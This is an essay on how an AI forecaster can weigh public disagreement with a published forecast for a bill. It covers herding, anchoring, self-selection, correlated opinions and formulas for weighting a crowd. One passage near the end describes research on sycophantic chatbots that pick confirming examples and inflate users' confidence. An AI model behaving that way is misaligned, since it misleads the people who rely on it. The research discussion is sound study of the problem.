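Another common fault is to overlook a way the event could happen. If the bill has a 46% chance of passing by the normal procedure and a 10% chance of passing by another route, and the two are independent, its overall chance of passing is 1 − 0.54 × 0.9, or about 51%.

The 38 arguments about the bill reduce to two. Some readers say that 40% of bills in this legislature become law, so a base rate of 20% is too low. The forecaster checks and finds that 40% is the share over a full two-year session, and that 20% is correct for bills with this little time left. The other readers say that supporters could attach the bill to the budget, which has to pass in June, but the legislature's rules forbid such amendments. Both arguments fail, so the forecast stays at 46%. They were still worth checking because either one, if correct, could have changed the forecast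 more than most news would.

A forecaster can't dismiss an argument by pointing to its own good record. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live questions for reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability. Attempts with errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as attempts without them. In a sample that small, luck can easily hide bad reasoning. The researchers then trained a model with a scoring guide that ignores outcomes and penalises unsupported changes in probability. The guide also allows a forecast to stay unchanged when further research gives no reason to revise it.

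The weak point of this procedure is that the forecaster checks its own work and may just defend its first answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) treats a language model's reasoning as a belief update and defines "belief entrenchment" as a systematic tendency to move further in the direction the model already leaned. A rational reasoner's updates shouldn't be predictable in this way. An operator could log rechecked forecasts to see whether those above 50% nearly always rise and those below nearly always fall. That pattern might mean that the rechecks only reinforce the first answer, or that the original forecasts were too close to 50%. The operator would need the eventual outcomes to tell which.

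### Disputes over the question and other borderline cases

When a reader disputes what the question means, the forecaster should reread the exact conditions before looking at any evidence. If the reader has misread them, a clearer explanation is enough, but if the forecaster has, it needs to recompute the forecast. In one case from Chai and colleagues, an agent working on a question about Airbnb's share price changed its forecast after checking whether an already known high fell within the period the question covered.

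Sometimes the wording really is ambiguous. Suppose the question about the bill didn't say whether the law had to be in force by 30 June or only signed. The forecaster gives a signature by that date a 46% chance and entry into force a 10% chance, and thinks there is a 75% chance that whoever settles the question will accept a signature. It should publish 37% (0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 10%), along with the forecast for each reading.

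Other replies fall between classes:

- A reader says that the forecaster ignored the committee vote, but the vote is on its list of evidence. This is an argument about weight. If the correct ratio turns out to be 3 instead of 2, the forecaster replaces one with the other and publishes 56%. It doesn't multiply by 3 on top of the 2.
- A reader points out that an article is out of date. In Tao and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 took undated pages about a win in 2018 as referring to an upcoming match. The date is a new fact, but the remedy is to remove the article from the evidence and recompute.
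- A reader links to somebody else's forecast. Without reasons or data, this is bare disagreement with a link attached. The forecaster should still open it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports that models gave a 72 to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. They relied on an industry consensus that proved wrong, and those that also found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as remote possibilities.
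- A reader claims to work for a committee member and says that the bill will pass. The forecaster can use this as a lead and search for confirmation. Until it finds some, the reply is little better than bare disagreement.
- A reader complains that a published 30% will make wavering legislators give up on the bill. This is a complaint about effects, but it is also a claim about what will cause the bill to fail. If the forecast has enough readers in the legislature for the claim to be plausible, the forecaster should treat it as an argument.

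### Whether language models move far enough on news

The procedure assumes that a language model can judge how much a fact should matter. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with a benchmark called EvolveCast. They took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 individual forecasts. When new comments on a question suggested that something might have happened, they searched the preceding week's news and picked the article closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

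The models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), with public weights. Each gave a forecast from the question alone and another after seeing the headline. The researchers compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. The models' forecasts mostly moved less than the crowd's, and even the best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no real change) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked for the direction alone, one model reached nearly 49%. The models were evidently better at judging the direction of a change than at expressing it as a probability. Giving them all the earlier news as well as the latest item did not consistently help.

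Part of the apparent caution may come from the method. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so a change from 62% to 66% could go unrecorded. A second measure, based on the probabilities the models assigned to the words of their own answers, gave similar results, but it is doubtful how well it reflects how likely they thought the event was.

Yuan and colleagues used the crowd as their standard because an outcome doesn't show what the evidence justified at the time. If the news justified 60%, a model that jumped to 100% was overconfident even if the event later happened. This is a good reason not to judge a single update by its outcome, but it is less persuasive over hundreds of questions, where a model that habitually jumps to 100% will be wrong often enough to get a poor Brier score.

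The crowd is also an imperfect standard. Its members may have read much more than the headline shown to the model, and Tao and colleagues note that EvolveCast matched news to questions after the fact. A model that moved less than the crowd may therefore have had less information. The crowd can also respond poorly to new information. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) sets out a way to test this for prediction markets by comparing price changes with changes in a benchmark probability. If the price regularly moves later to close a gap with the benchmark, it under-reacted at first. When the crowd is also the source of the public pushback, scoring a forecaster by how closely it follows the crowd rewards it for giving in.

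*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) evaluates updates without using a crowd. It reports the correlation between the change in a model's log odds and the change implied by the model's own likelihood ratios. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would get a perfect score.

More recent tests use much stronger models and let them search. In *FutureSim* (2026), Goel, Chandak and colleagues had agents forecast 330 events from the first three months of 2026 while news arrived day by day. The questions were open-ended, and GPT 5.5, the best agent, ended with the correct answer as its top choice on 24.8% of them. When it answered each question from scratch one day before the outcome, it got 31.2% right. Its earlier forecasts may have held it back in the first setting, but it could also give each question more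 attention in the second. The researchers also started several agents from the weakest agent's forecasts. None recovered enough to score better than making no forecast, even though they could see that their scores were negative.

Tao and colleagues measured how much Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its forecasts compared with the market. When the model kept its last forecast and notes, its changes averaged 0.76 times the size of the market's. When it had no memory, they averaged 1.24 times the market's and went in the same direction only half the time. The smaller changes came with slightly better Brier scores (0.228 compared with 0.237), so moving less than the market was not necessarily a fault. But notes can preserve mistakes. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September, all four models lowered their forecasts of a rise because their notes focused on weak inflation,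 while the market moved the other way.

Language models do use new evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at several dates. When the models had search tools but no memory of their earlier forecasts, their average error fell by 0.071 between dates separated by a lot of new evidence, and by 0.007 between dates separated by little. (These are Brier scores for questions with several options, so they aren't comparable with the others here.) The market improved more than twice as much as the models over the life of an event, though it may have had information that the models' news archive lacked. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) also found that search made forecasts more accurate, but that agents still struggled to turn relevant evidence into calibrated probabilities.

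After an important new fact, an AI forecaster could therefore calculate its new forecast in two ways and compare the results. The first method multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio. The second starts again with all the evidence, including the new fact but not the old forecast, and averages several runs. For the bill, the first method gives 46%. If the second gave 65%, the forecaster would need to find out whether the old forecast contained a mistake or the new runs had counted some evidence twice.

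## Summarising opinions that herd or anchor on the published number

The 350 readers who reject the 30% forecast for the bill without giving a reason did not form their opinions independently. Some copied earlier replies, and all had seen the forecast, which probably pulled their own numbers toward it. They also disagreed strongly enough to write, while most readers who thought 30% was about right stayed silent. Anchoring and self-selection distort the replies in opposite directions, so correcting for only one can produce a worse summary than the raw median.

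### How a crowd can ignore what its members know

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, leaving the 51% chance that A is better, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

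Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. A person is in a cascade if their action no longer depends on their private information. Their model is easy to apply to a comment thread. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to be too low or too high, and each reader has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Readers post their verdicts one after another:

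1. The first reader posts whatever their hint suggests.
2. The second reader can infer that hint. If their own hint agrees, they post the same verdict. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third reader repeats them whatever their own hint suggests, because two verdicts outweigh one hint.
4. The fourth reader knows that the third would have posted the same thing anyway, so they are in the same position and also repeat the verdict. So does everyone after them.

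If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third reader is in the same position as the first. With these numbers, a cascade begins after two readers 79% of the time, and the chance that none has begun after ten readers is 0.04%. Readers eventually settle on the right verdict about 75% of the time and on the wrong one otherwise.

A thread of 350 replies that all say "too low" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (75.3/24.7). One reader's hint has a ratio of 2.3 (70/30), so the other 349 replies add very little. If all 350 readers had posted their own hints, the majority would almost always have been right.

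Cascades also rest on so little information that, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, a small piece of public news can reverse one. If a thread swings from "too low" to "too high" after a minor news story, that doesn't mean hundreds of people have independently reconsidered.

Real threads are less extreme than the model, in which people see only one another's verdicts. If later readers could see the hints themselves, contrary hints would accumulate and eventually overturn a bad start. Readers who post reasons therefore help later readers more than those who post only a verdict. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and conclude that watching other people can pool information efficiently or block learning completely.

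Banerjee notes that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. An operator who wants a public discussion could similarly divide readers at random among several threads and let them see only their own. If different threads end in opposite verdicts, the early replies probably decided the outcome, and the operator should count threads instead of replies.

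### Why experiments on social influence disagree

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times, and earned money only for accuracy. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The range of answers also shifted so that the true value lay closer to its edge, and the students became more confident.

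An identity helps to explain this result. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the true value is 60 and three people say 20, 50 and 80. Their average squared error is 700 and the variance is 600, so the squared error of the group's average is 100. If they all move halfway to that average, they say 35, 50 and 65. Their average squared error falls to 250, but the variance falls to 150, so the squared error of the group's average is still 100.

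Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that influence could also make the group more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw only those neighbours' average answer. After two revisions, the spread of answers had fallen by 43%, the error of the group's mean by 10% and the error of its median by 12%. Like Dalkey's holdouts, people with more accurate first answers revised them less, even after adjusting for how far their answers were from their neighbours' average. In the centralised networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else. The group moved toward that person's answer, which helped or hurt accuracy depending on whether that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

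Network structure can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, since nobody in them had a privileged position either. Part of the explanation may be that the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of 10%. Lorenz and colleagues did observe a slight fall in the group's error.

The effect of social influence also depends on the group's initial answers. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting if their first answers had a long tail of very high values. A few extreme answers dominate a plain average, but they usually lose weight when some people become more influential than others. Without a long tail, groups did better when influence stayed equal. *Effects of Social Influence on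 the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had similarly found, using a mathematical model, that the benefit of influence depended on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so replies about the bill have no tail of this kind, and there is less reason to expect influence to help. This is only an inference, because Almaatouq and colleagues studied estimates of quantities, not forecasts. In a later experiment on financial forecasting, Becker found that groups converged on the average of their first answers.

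A typical comment section is also closer to the centralised network. If the site sorts replies by likes, most readers see the same few at the top. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation as the key network property that governs how accurate crowds are. The operator could show replies in a random order, which would at least stop the same two or three people from influencing everyone.

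Some questions mislead a crowd from the start. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) gave 52 students multiple-choice questions, some of which had an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong. The students answered ten times and saw anonymous counts of other people's answers between rounds. They could earn a smaller reward for saying "I am not sure". About half of those who first said they were unsure ended with the right answer, compared with about a quarter of those who started with a wrong one. The committee vote could mislead readers in the same way if they don't know how often approved bills fail. An operator should offer a "not sure" option to avoid counting guesses as opinions.

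### The pull of the published number

Anchoring affects even people with relevant expertise. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes work by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions toward random numbers. In one experiment, they generated the number themselves by rolling dice. The paper also reports a similar test of an AI model called Jev, in which adding an irrelevant dice roll to a description of a shoplifting case changed the average sentence implied by the model's answers.

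Unlike a dice roll, a published forecast may contain real information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests whether language models respond to this difference by presenting the same numbers either as random output or as figures from a reliable source. Its index is the difference between the logarithms of the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates, divided by the difference between the logarithms of the anchors. A value of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. If the index is higher for the reliable source, the model is distinguishing useful numbers from useless ones.

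Readers may therefore be reasonable in moving toward the 30%. The operator still has to remove that shift from their answers, because it repeats the forecaster's own opinion.

People give numbers from AI systems a lot of weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people on a university course made forecasts, saw a recommendation and forecast again. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.65 to a recommendation described as coming from a company's AI, and 0.55 to one from a personal AI or a human expert. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.79 for the 0.65 figure. A different calculation, which averages each participant's behaviour separately, gives weights of 0.38 to 0.44. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants assessing pathology images moved 51% of the way to an AI's estimate on average, and that the pull was stronger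 under time pressure.

A verdict without a number can also change people's beliefs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 Americans judge from photographs how likely it was that someone was over 21. An AI then told them only whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21. Beliefs moved toward the AI's verdict by 7 percentage points on average. They moved most when the verdict contradicted a confident belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

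In all of these experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Readers of a published forecast often haven't formed a view before they see it, so it could influence them more strongly. Readers who post objections may be less influenced than most.

The operator can estimate a reader's private view by treating the stated log odds as a mixture:

stated = *w* × published + (1 − *w*) × private

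Suppose *w*, the weight on the published forecast, is 0.3. The log odds of the published 30% are −0.85 and those of a stated 80% are 1.39, so the private log odds are (1.39 + 0.3 × 0.85)/0.7 = 2.34, which is a probability of 91%.

This result depends heavily on *w*. With a weight of 0.1, the private view would be 84%, and with 0.5 it would be 97%. The operator could measure the weight by showing the forecast to a second random sample of people before asking for their probabilities. If the median was 51% in this sample and 60% in the blind sample, the weight would be about 0.29.

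The inferred private view also depends on the scale used for mixing. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that people combine their own estimates of quantities with other people's through a weighted geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging logarithms. Mixing log odds applies the same idea to odds. Mixing plain probabilities with a weight of 0.3 would imply that the reader's private view was 101%, which is impossible. But in Kovach and colleagues' data, rules that move a belief part of the way to a target on the probability scale fitted better than a modified version of Bayes' rule. The log-odds formula is a convenient approximation and has not been established as a general description of how people respond to forecasts.

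### Who replies

Even a perfect correction for anchoring would recover only the private views of the people who replied. Suppose 10,000 people read the forecast, divided equally among five private views. The further a reader's view is from the published number, the more likely they are to reply. The table shows who would reply to a forecast of 30%, and who would reply if it were 90% instead.

| Private view | Readers | Replies to a 30% forecast | Replies to a 90% forecast |
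|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,000 | 10 | 220 |
| 45% | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 91% | 2,000 | 220 | 10 |

In the example of the bill, the median reader thinks 60%. When the forecaster publishes 30%, the median respondent privately thinks 91% but says 80%, because they give the forecast a weight of 0.3. The anchoring correction turns the 80% back into 91%, which is that respondent's private view but is further from the median reader's.

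If the forecaster had published 90%, the median respondent would have privately thought 30% but said 52%. The same public would have called 30% much too low or 90% much too high, depending on which number it saw. A forecaster that followed the replies it received could repeatedly raise and lower its forecast without anyone learning anything about the bill.

The operator can't correct for this using the replies alone, because it doesn't know what share of the people with each view stayed silent. Weighting the replies by age or party helps only if those who reply resemble the silent members of their own group. Counting likes has the same problem, since people choose whether to click.

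The blind sample's 60% is a much better summary, because the operator chose whom to ask. Disagreement with the published number can't affect who answers, because nobody in the sample has seen it. Some people will still ignore the survey, perhaps because the bill doesn't interest them, so the operator should report how many people it invited as well as how many answered.

The operator should use the 60% and leave out the 80%, because averaging the two would reintroduce the selection bias. The voluntary replies are still useful for the facts and arguments they contain.

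### The effective number of opinions

The 200 people in the blind sample didn't copy one another's replies, but their errors are still correlated because many of them read the same newspapers, follow the same commentators and misunderstand the same parliamentary rules. The effective number of opinions measures how much this reduces the value of a large sample.

If *n* people's errors are independent and each has variance *σ*², their average has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. That is the variance one would get from this number of independent opinions:

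*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, 200 readers are worth 200/40.8, or about 5, independent opinions. Adding readers hardly changes this, since 350 would also be worth about 5 and the total can never exceed 1/*r*. Reducing the correlation helps far more. At 0.05, the same 200 readers would be worth about 18.

Suppose a typical reader's error is 1 on the log-odds scale. If the 200 readers' errors were independent, the typical error of their average would be only 0.07, or a range of 58 to 62% around the sample's 60%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the typical error of the average would be 0.45, or a range of 49 to 70%. A survey's ordinary margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, because it only measures how closely the sample matches the whole readership, and readers as a whole may be wrong in the same direction.

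An operator can't estimate the correlation from the spread of answers to a single question, because a shared error shifts all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. The operator could instead ask readers many questions with known numerical answers, such as what share of bills passed in past sessions, and check how often they err in the same direction. The formula assumes that all pairs of readers' errors are equally correlated. If supporters of each party share one set of sources, the number of such groups may matter more than the number of people.

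### When the opinions already contain an AI's forecast

Respondents who haven't seen the forecast may still have asked a chatbot about the bill. Suppose all 200 readers consult the same AI, receive the same number and give it a weight of 0.55 to 0.65, as participants did in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. If the AI's error is as large as a typical reader's own and independent of it, the correlation between the readers' answers is 0.60 to 0.78, and the 200 answers carry as much information as 1.3 to 1.7 independent opinions. When participants in that experiment saw numbers from two AI systems, they gave their own first answer a weight of only 0.35.

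If readers consult a chatbot that runs on the same model as the forecaster, much of their feedback repeats the forecaster's own opinion. Their agreement is then weak evidence for the forecast.

Readers who have consulted a chatbot may also be more confident than they should be. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this could happen even to a perfectly rational person. If the chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes them for a fair sample, each example raises the user's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. The researchers tested this with 557 people who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers were even. When the chatbot showed random sequences that followed the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% under GPT-5.1's default behaviour.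 The default chatbot raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable. A reader who asks a chatbot to confirm that the bill will pass may therefore return to the thread much surer of it without any new information.

If the forecaster checked a prediction market before settling on 30%, and many respondents took their numbers from the same market, using their answers would count the market's estimate twice.

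Some forecasters may account for the crowd more deliberately. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompting a language model to predict whether human forecasters will be too high or too low, and to adjust its own forecast in the opposite direction. A forecaster that has done this already expects the public to disagree, so only disagreement that differs from what it predicted would give it new information.

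The survey should therefore ask respondents whether they consulted an AI or another forecast, and which one. The operator can then compare the median forecasts of those who did and those who did not. The operator should also have the forecaster make and store one forecast without access to market prices, other people's predictions or opinion polls about the bill. Combining the readers' 60% with that forecast avoids counting public opinion twice.

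## How much weight unsupported disagreement deserves

After checking the committee report and the readers' arguments, the forecaster gives the bill a 46% chance. The 200 readers in the blind sample gave a median of 60%. They supplied no reasons for the forecaster to check, but their median may still contain information, because some readers follow the legislature closely and people often know more than they would put in a reply. The forecaster has to decide how far to move from 46% toward 60%.

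### Equal weight or holding firm

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News*, imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable at this in the past. Christensen argues that each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Any reason for trusting one of them more must be independent of the disputed sum, so neither can dismiss the other for getting it wrong.

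*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) states the equal weight view as a general rule. When an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should be the one you would have given for a disagreement of that kind before thinking the question through. If the adviser is as reliable as you are, that probability is 50%.

Despite its name, the rule gives more weight to more accurate advisers. Suppose a forecaster's yes-or-no verdicts are right 80% of the time, a critic's are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The forecaster is right and the critic wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. So when they disagree, the forecaster is right 32 times out of 44, and its confidence should fall from 80% to 73%. Its confidence should stay at 80% if the critic is only guessing, or if the objections come from a comment thread that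 would object to any forecast.

Elga supports the rule with an argument about track records. Suppose someone always trusts their own verdict more than that of an equally reliable adviser. After many disagreements, they will think they were probably right in most of them and conclude that they are the better judge, without having checked a single answer. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake if it counted every objection it rejected as evidence that its readers are unreliable. It should compare its record with theirs only on questions that have been settled.

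Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view they would split the difference and both say 80%, and it seems wrong to call that reasonable when nothing in the evidence supports it. Kelly thinks what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on one another's opinions. Someone who read the evidence correctly may therefore stay closer to their first answer than someone who misread it.

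This advice is hard to follow because people who have misread the evidence usually feel as sure as those who haven't. An AI forecaster can follow it in part by redoing its calculation, as it did when readers questioned its base rate, though it may repeat the same mistake. Kelly also accepts that when many reliable people independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence. But readers who share sources amount to far fewer independent opinions than there are readers, so this concession gives a crowd less weight than it might seem to.

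Neither view requires a forecaster with a long scored record to move halfway toward an anonymous crowd's estimate. Elga's rule gives half the weight only to an adviser known to be equally reliable, and a scored record is the kind of independent evidence Christensen asks for. But a good average score doesn't show that the forecaster has read the evidence correctly this time, and a crowd that nobody has scored may still be reliable. The operator can find out how reliable it is by asking similar samples of readers about other questions and comparing their answers with the outcomes.

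### Why honest people might have to agree

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved a result that seems to require giving disagreement much more weight. If two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

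The proof considers all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge. In every one of them, the first person's private information leads to the same probability for the event, *p*. The probability given only the common knowledge is an average of these, so it is also *p*. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's probability, *q*, so *p* equals *q*.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two such people would reach agreement. They take turns announcing their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other, and if there are finitely many possible observations, they agree after finitely many steps. They may still leave information unused when they agree. Suppose each person tosses a coin in private and the event is that the two coins match. Both say 50% whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing, even though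 they would know the answer if they told each other how their coins landed.

The readers and the AI forecaster don't meet the theorem's conditions. They don't share a prior, few readers update by Bayes' rule, and some may not be honest. A reader who answers a survey once never hears how the forecaster responded, so the numbers don't become common knowledge either. So the theorem gives the forecaster no reason to move all the way to 60%, or to expect the readers to come down to 46%.

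*Disagreement Is Unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) shows that people with a common prior can't openly predict which way they will disagree. If an operator can predict that readers will call its forecasts for government bills too low, then either the two sides started from different priors or one is failing to learn from the other. The outcomes of past bills can show which side has been more accurate.

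### What people do with advice

In experiments, people tend to stay close to their own first answer. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimates, and let them revise. Participants gave their own estimates roughly 70% of the weight and the advice 30%, a tendency the researchers call egocentric discounting. They suggest this happens because people can see the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. An AI forecaster is in a similar position when it compares pages of its own research with someone's unexplained estimate of 60%.

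Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. An operator that keeps scores can avoid this asymmetry by treating the crowd's hits and misses the same way.

Giving advice a steady weight of 30% sacrifices little accuracy compared with giving it half the weight. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a weight of 50% cuts the squared error by 50%, and a weight of 30% cuts it by 42%. But Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that the 30% is an average across different behaviours. People often choose one estimate and ignore the other, and at other times they average the two. If someone ignores the advice in 40% of cases and averages in the other 60%, the mean weight is still 30%, but the squared error falls by only 30%.

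Soll and Larrick worked out when averaging two people's estimates is more accurate than choosing one. It depends on how much the two people differ in accuracy, how likely the chooser is to identify the better one, and how often the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors partly cancel. Averaging did better across a wide range of realistic conditions, and most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

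Suppose one person's typical error is 0.6 and another's is 0.9. If the errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a squared error of (0.36 + 0.81)/4 = 0.29. The better person alone has a squared error of 0.36, so averaging beats even always choosing the better person. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a squared error of 0.43, and always choosing the better person does better. But someone choosing between them would have to pick the better person at least 85% of the time to match the average.

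People rarely have enough evidence about each other to choose that well. A long scored record makes the choice much easier and also allows weights between the two extremes.

### The best weight for a crowd

Let *s*₁ be the forecaster's typical error in log odds, *s*₂ the typical error of the crowd's median, and *r* the correlation between them. If the forecaster gives the crowd a weight of *w* and keeps 1 − *w* for itself, and neither side is biased in one direction, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is:

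(1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r s*₁*s*₂

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

*w* = (*s*₁² − *r s*₁*s*₂)/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂)

For the bill, suppose that *s*₁ is 0.6, *s*₂ is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5. The weight is then 0.09/0.63, or about 0.14. The forecaster's 46% has log odds of −0.16 and 60% has log odds of 0.41, a difference of 0.57. The forecaster adds 0.14 × 0.57 = 0.08 to its own log odds and arrives at 48%.

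This assumes the readers had heard about the committee vote when they answered. If they answered before the vote, the forecaster should first combine their 60% with the original 30%, then adjust the result for the vote, which gives 51%.

The typical error falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, which improves the expected Brier score by less than 0.001. Moving halfway to these readers' estimate would produce a forecast of 53% and a typical error of 0.65, which is worse than ignoring them.

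If the forecaster and the crowd are equally accurate, the formula gives each half the weight at any correlation below 1, which is the equal weight view. The crowd's weight falls to zero when *r* equals *s*₁/*s*₂, which is 0.67 in the example. The crowd's error is then the forecaster's error plus unrelated noise, so the crowd can't help correct it. A group of readers might come close to this if they took their numbers from a chatbot running on the forecaster's model and then added their own mistakes.

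Above that correlation the weight is negative, because the crowd tends to exaggerate the forecaster's errors. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight would be −0.24, so the forecaster should respond to the readers' 60% by lowering its forecast to 43%. An operator should use a weight of zero unless it has a great deal of evidence for a negative one.

The result is even more sensitive to the crowd's accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 readers with a typical error of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the error of their average was 0.45. The 0.9 used here corresponds to readers with a typical error of 2. If the crowd's error were 0.45, the crowd would deserve 77% of the weight and the forecast would rise to 57%. General impressions of how well informed the public is can't show which error is right.

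### Estimating the weight from settled questions

The operator can't observe *s*₁, *s*₂ or *r* directly, because an outcome shows only whether a bill passed, not what probability the evidence justified. But the operator can estimate the weight without knowing them if it works with probabilities instead of log odds.

A forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the best attainable by the square of its error. The difference between the crowd's average Brier score and the forecaster's is therefore an estimate of *s*₂² − *s*₁², with the errors now measured in probability. The average squared gap between their two forecasts, *D*, estimates *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂, which is the bottom half of the formula. Substituting both gives:

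*w* = ½ − (crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score)/(2*D*)

Suppose that on 300 settled questions the forecaster's average Brier score was 0.150, the blind sample's was 0.178, and *D* was 0.039, corresponding to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points. The weight is then 0.5 − 0.028/0.078, or 0.14. Moving 14% of the way from 46% to 60% again gives 48%.

The crowd deserves some weight as long as its Brier score is worse than the forecaster's by less than *D*. So a clearly less accurate crowd can still improve the forecast if its number often differs from the forecaster's.

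The operator should compare the median of a blind sample with a forecast stored before the system saw any public opinion. Both forecasts must date from the same moment, or the later one will benefit from extra news. Using the published forecast instead of the stored one would hide part of the difference.

With 300 questions and the figures above, the standard error of the weight is about 0.11, so the data are compatible with a weight of zero or 0.3. Most topics will have far fewer settled questions, so the operator could start with the weight estimated from all its questions and move toward a separate weight for each topic as results accumulate. It should also count related questions together, because ten bills that fail when a government collapses provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

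Two good forecasters will agree because both are tracking the same events, so a high correlation between their forecasts doesn't by itself mean that their errors are correlated. But if the forecasts are almost identical, combining them adds little. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and market prices. When forecasts are that close, *D* is nearly zero and chance differences in the scores can produce absurd weights, although the choice of weight then hardly affects the combined forecast.

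### When a model chooses the weight itself

Instead of using the formula, an operator could show a language model the crowd's median and let it decide how far to revise its forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Each model made three forecasts on each of 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The researchers then gave the models the human forecasters' median and asked them to revise. They warned the models in the prompt that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and asked them to explain how they had balanced the risks of trusting the crowd too little and too much.

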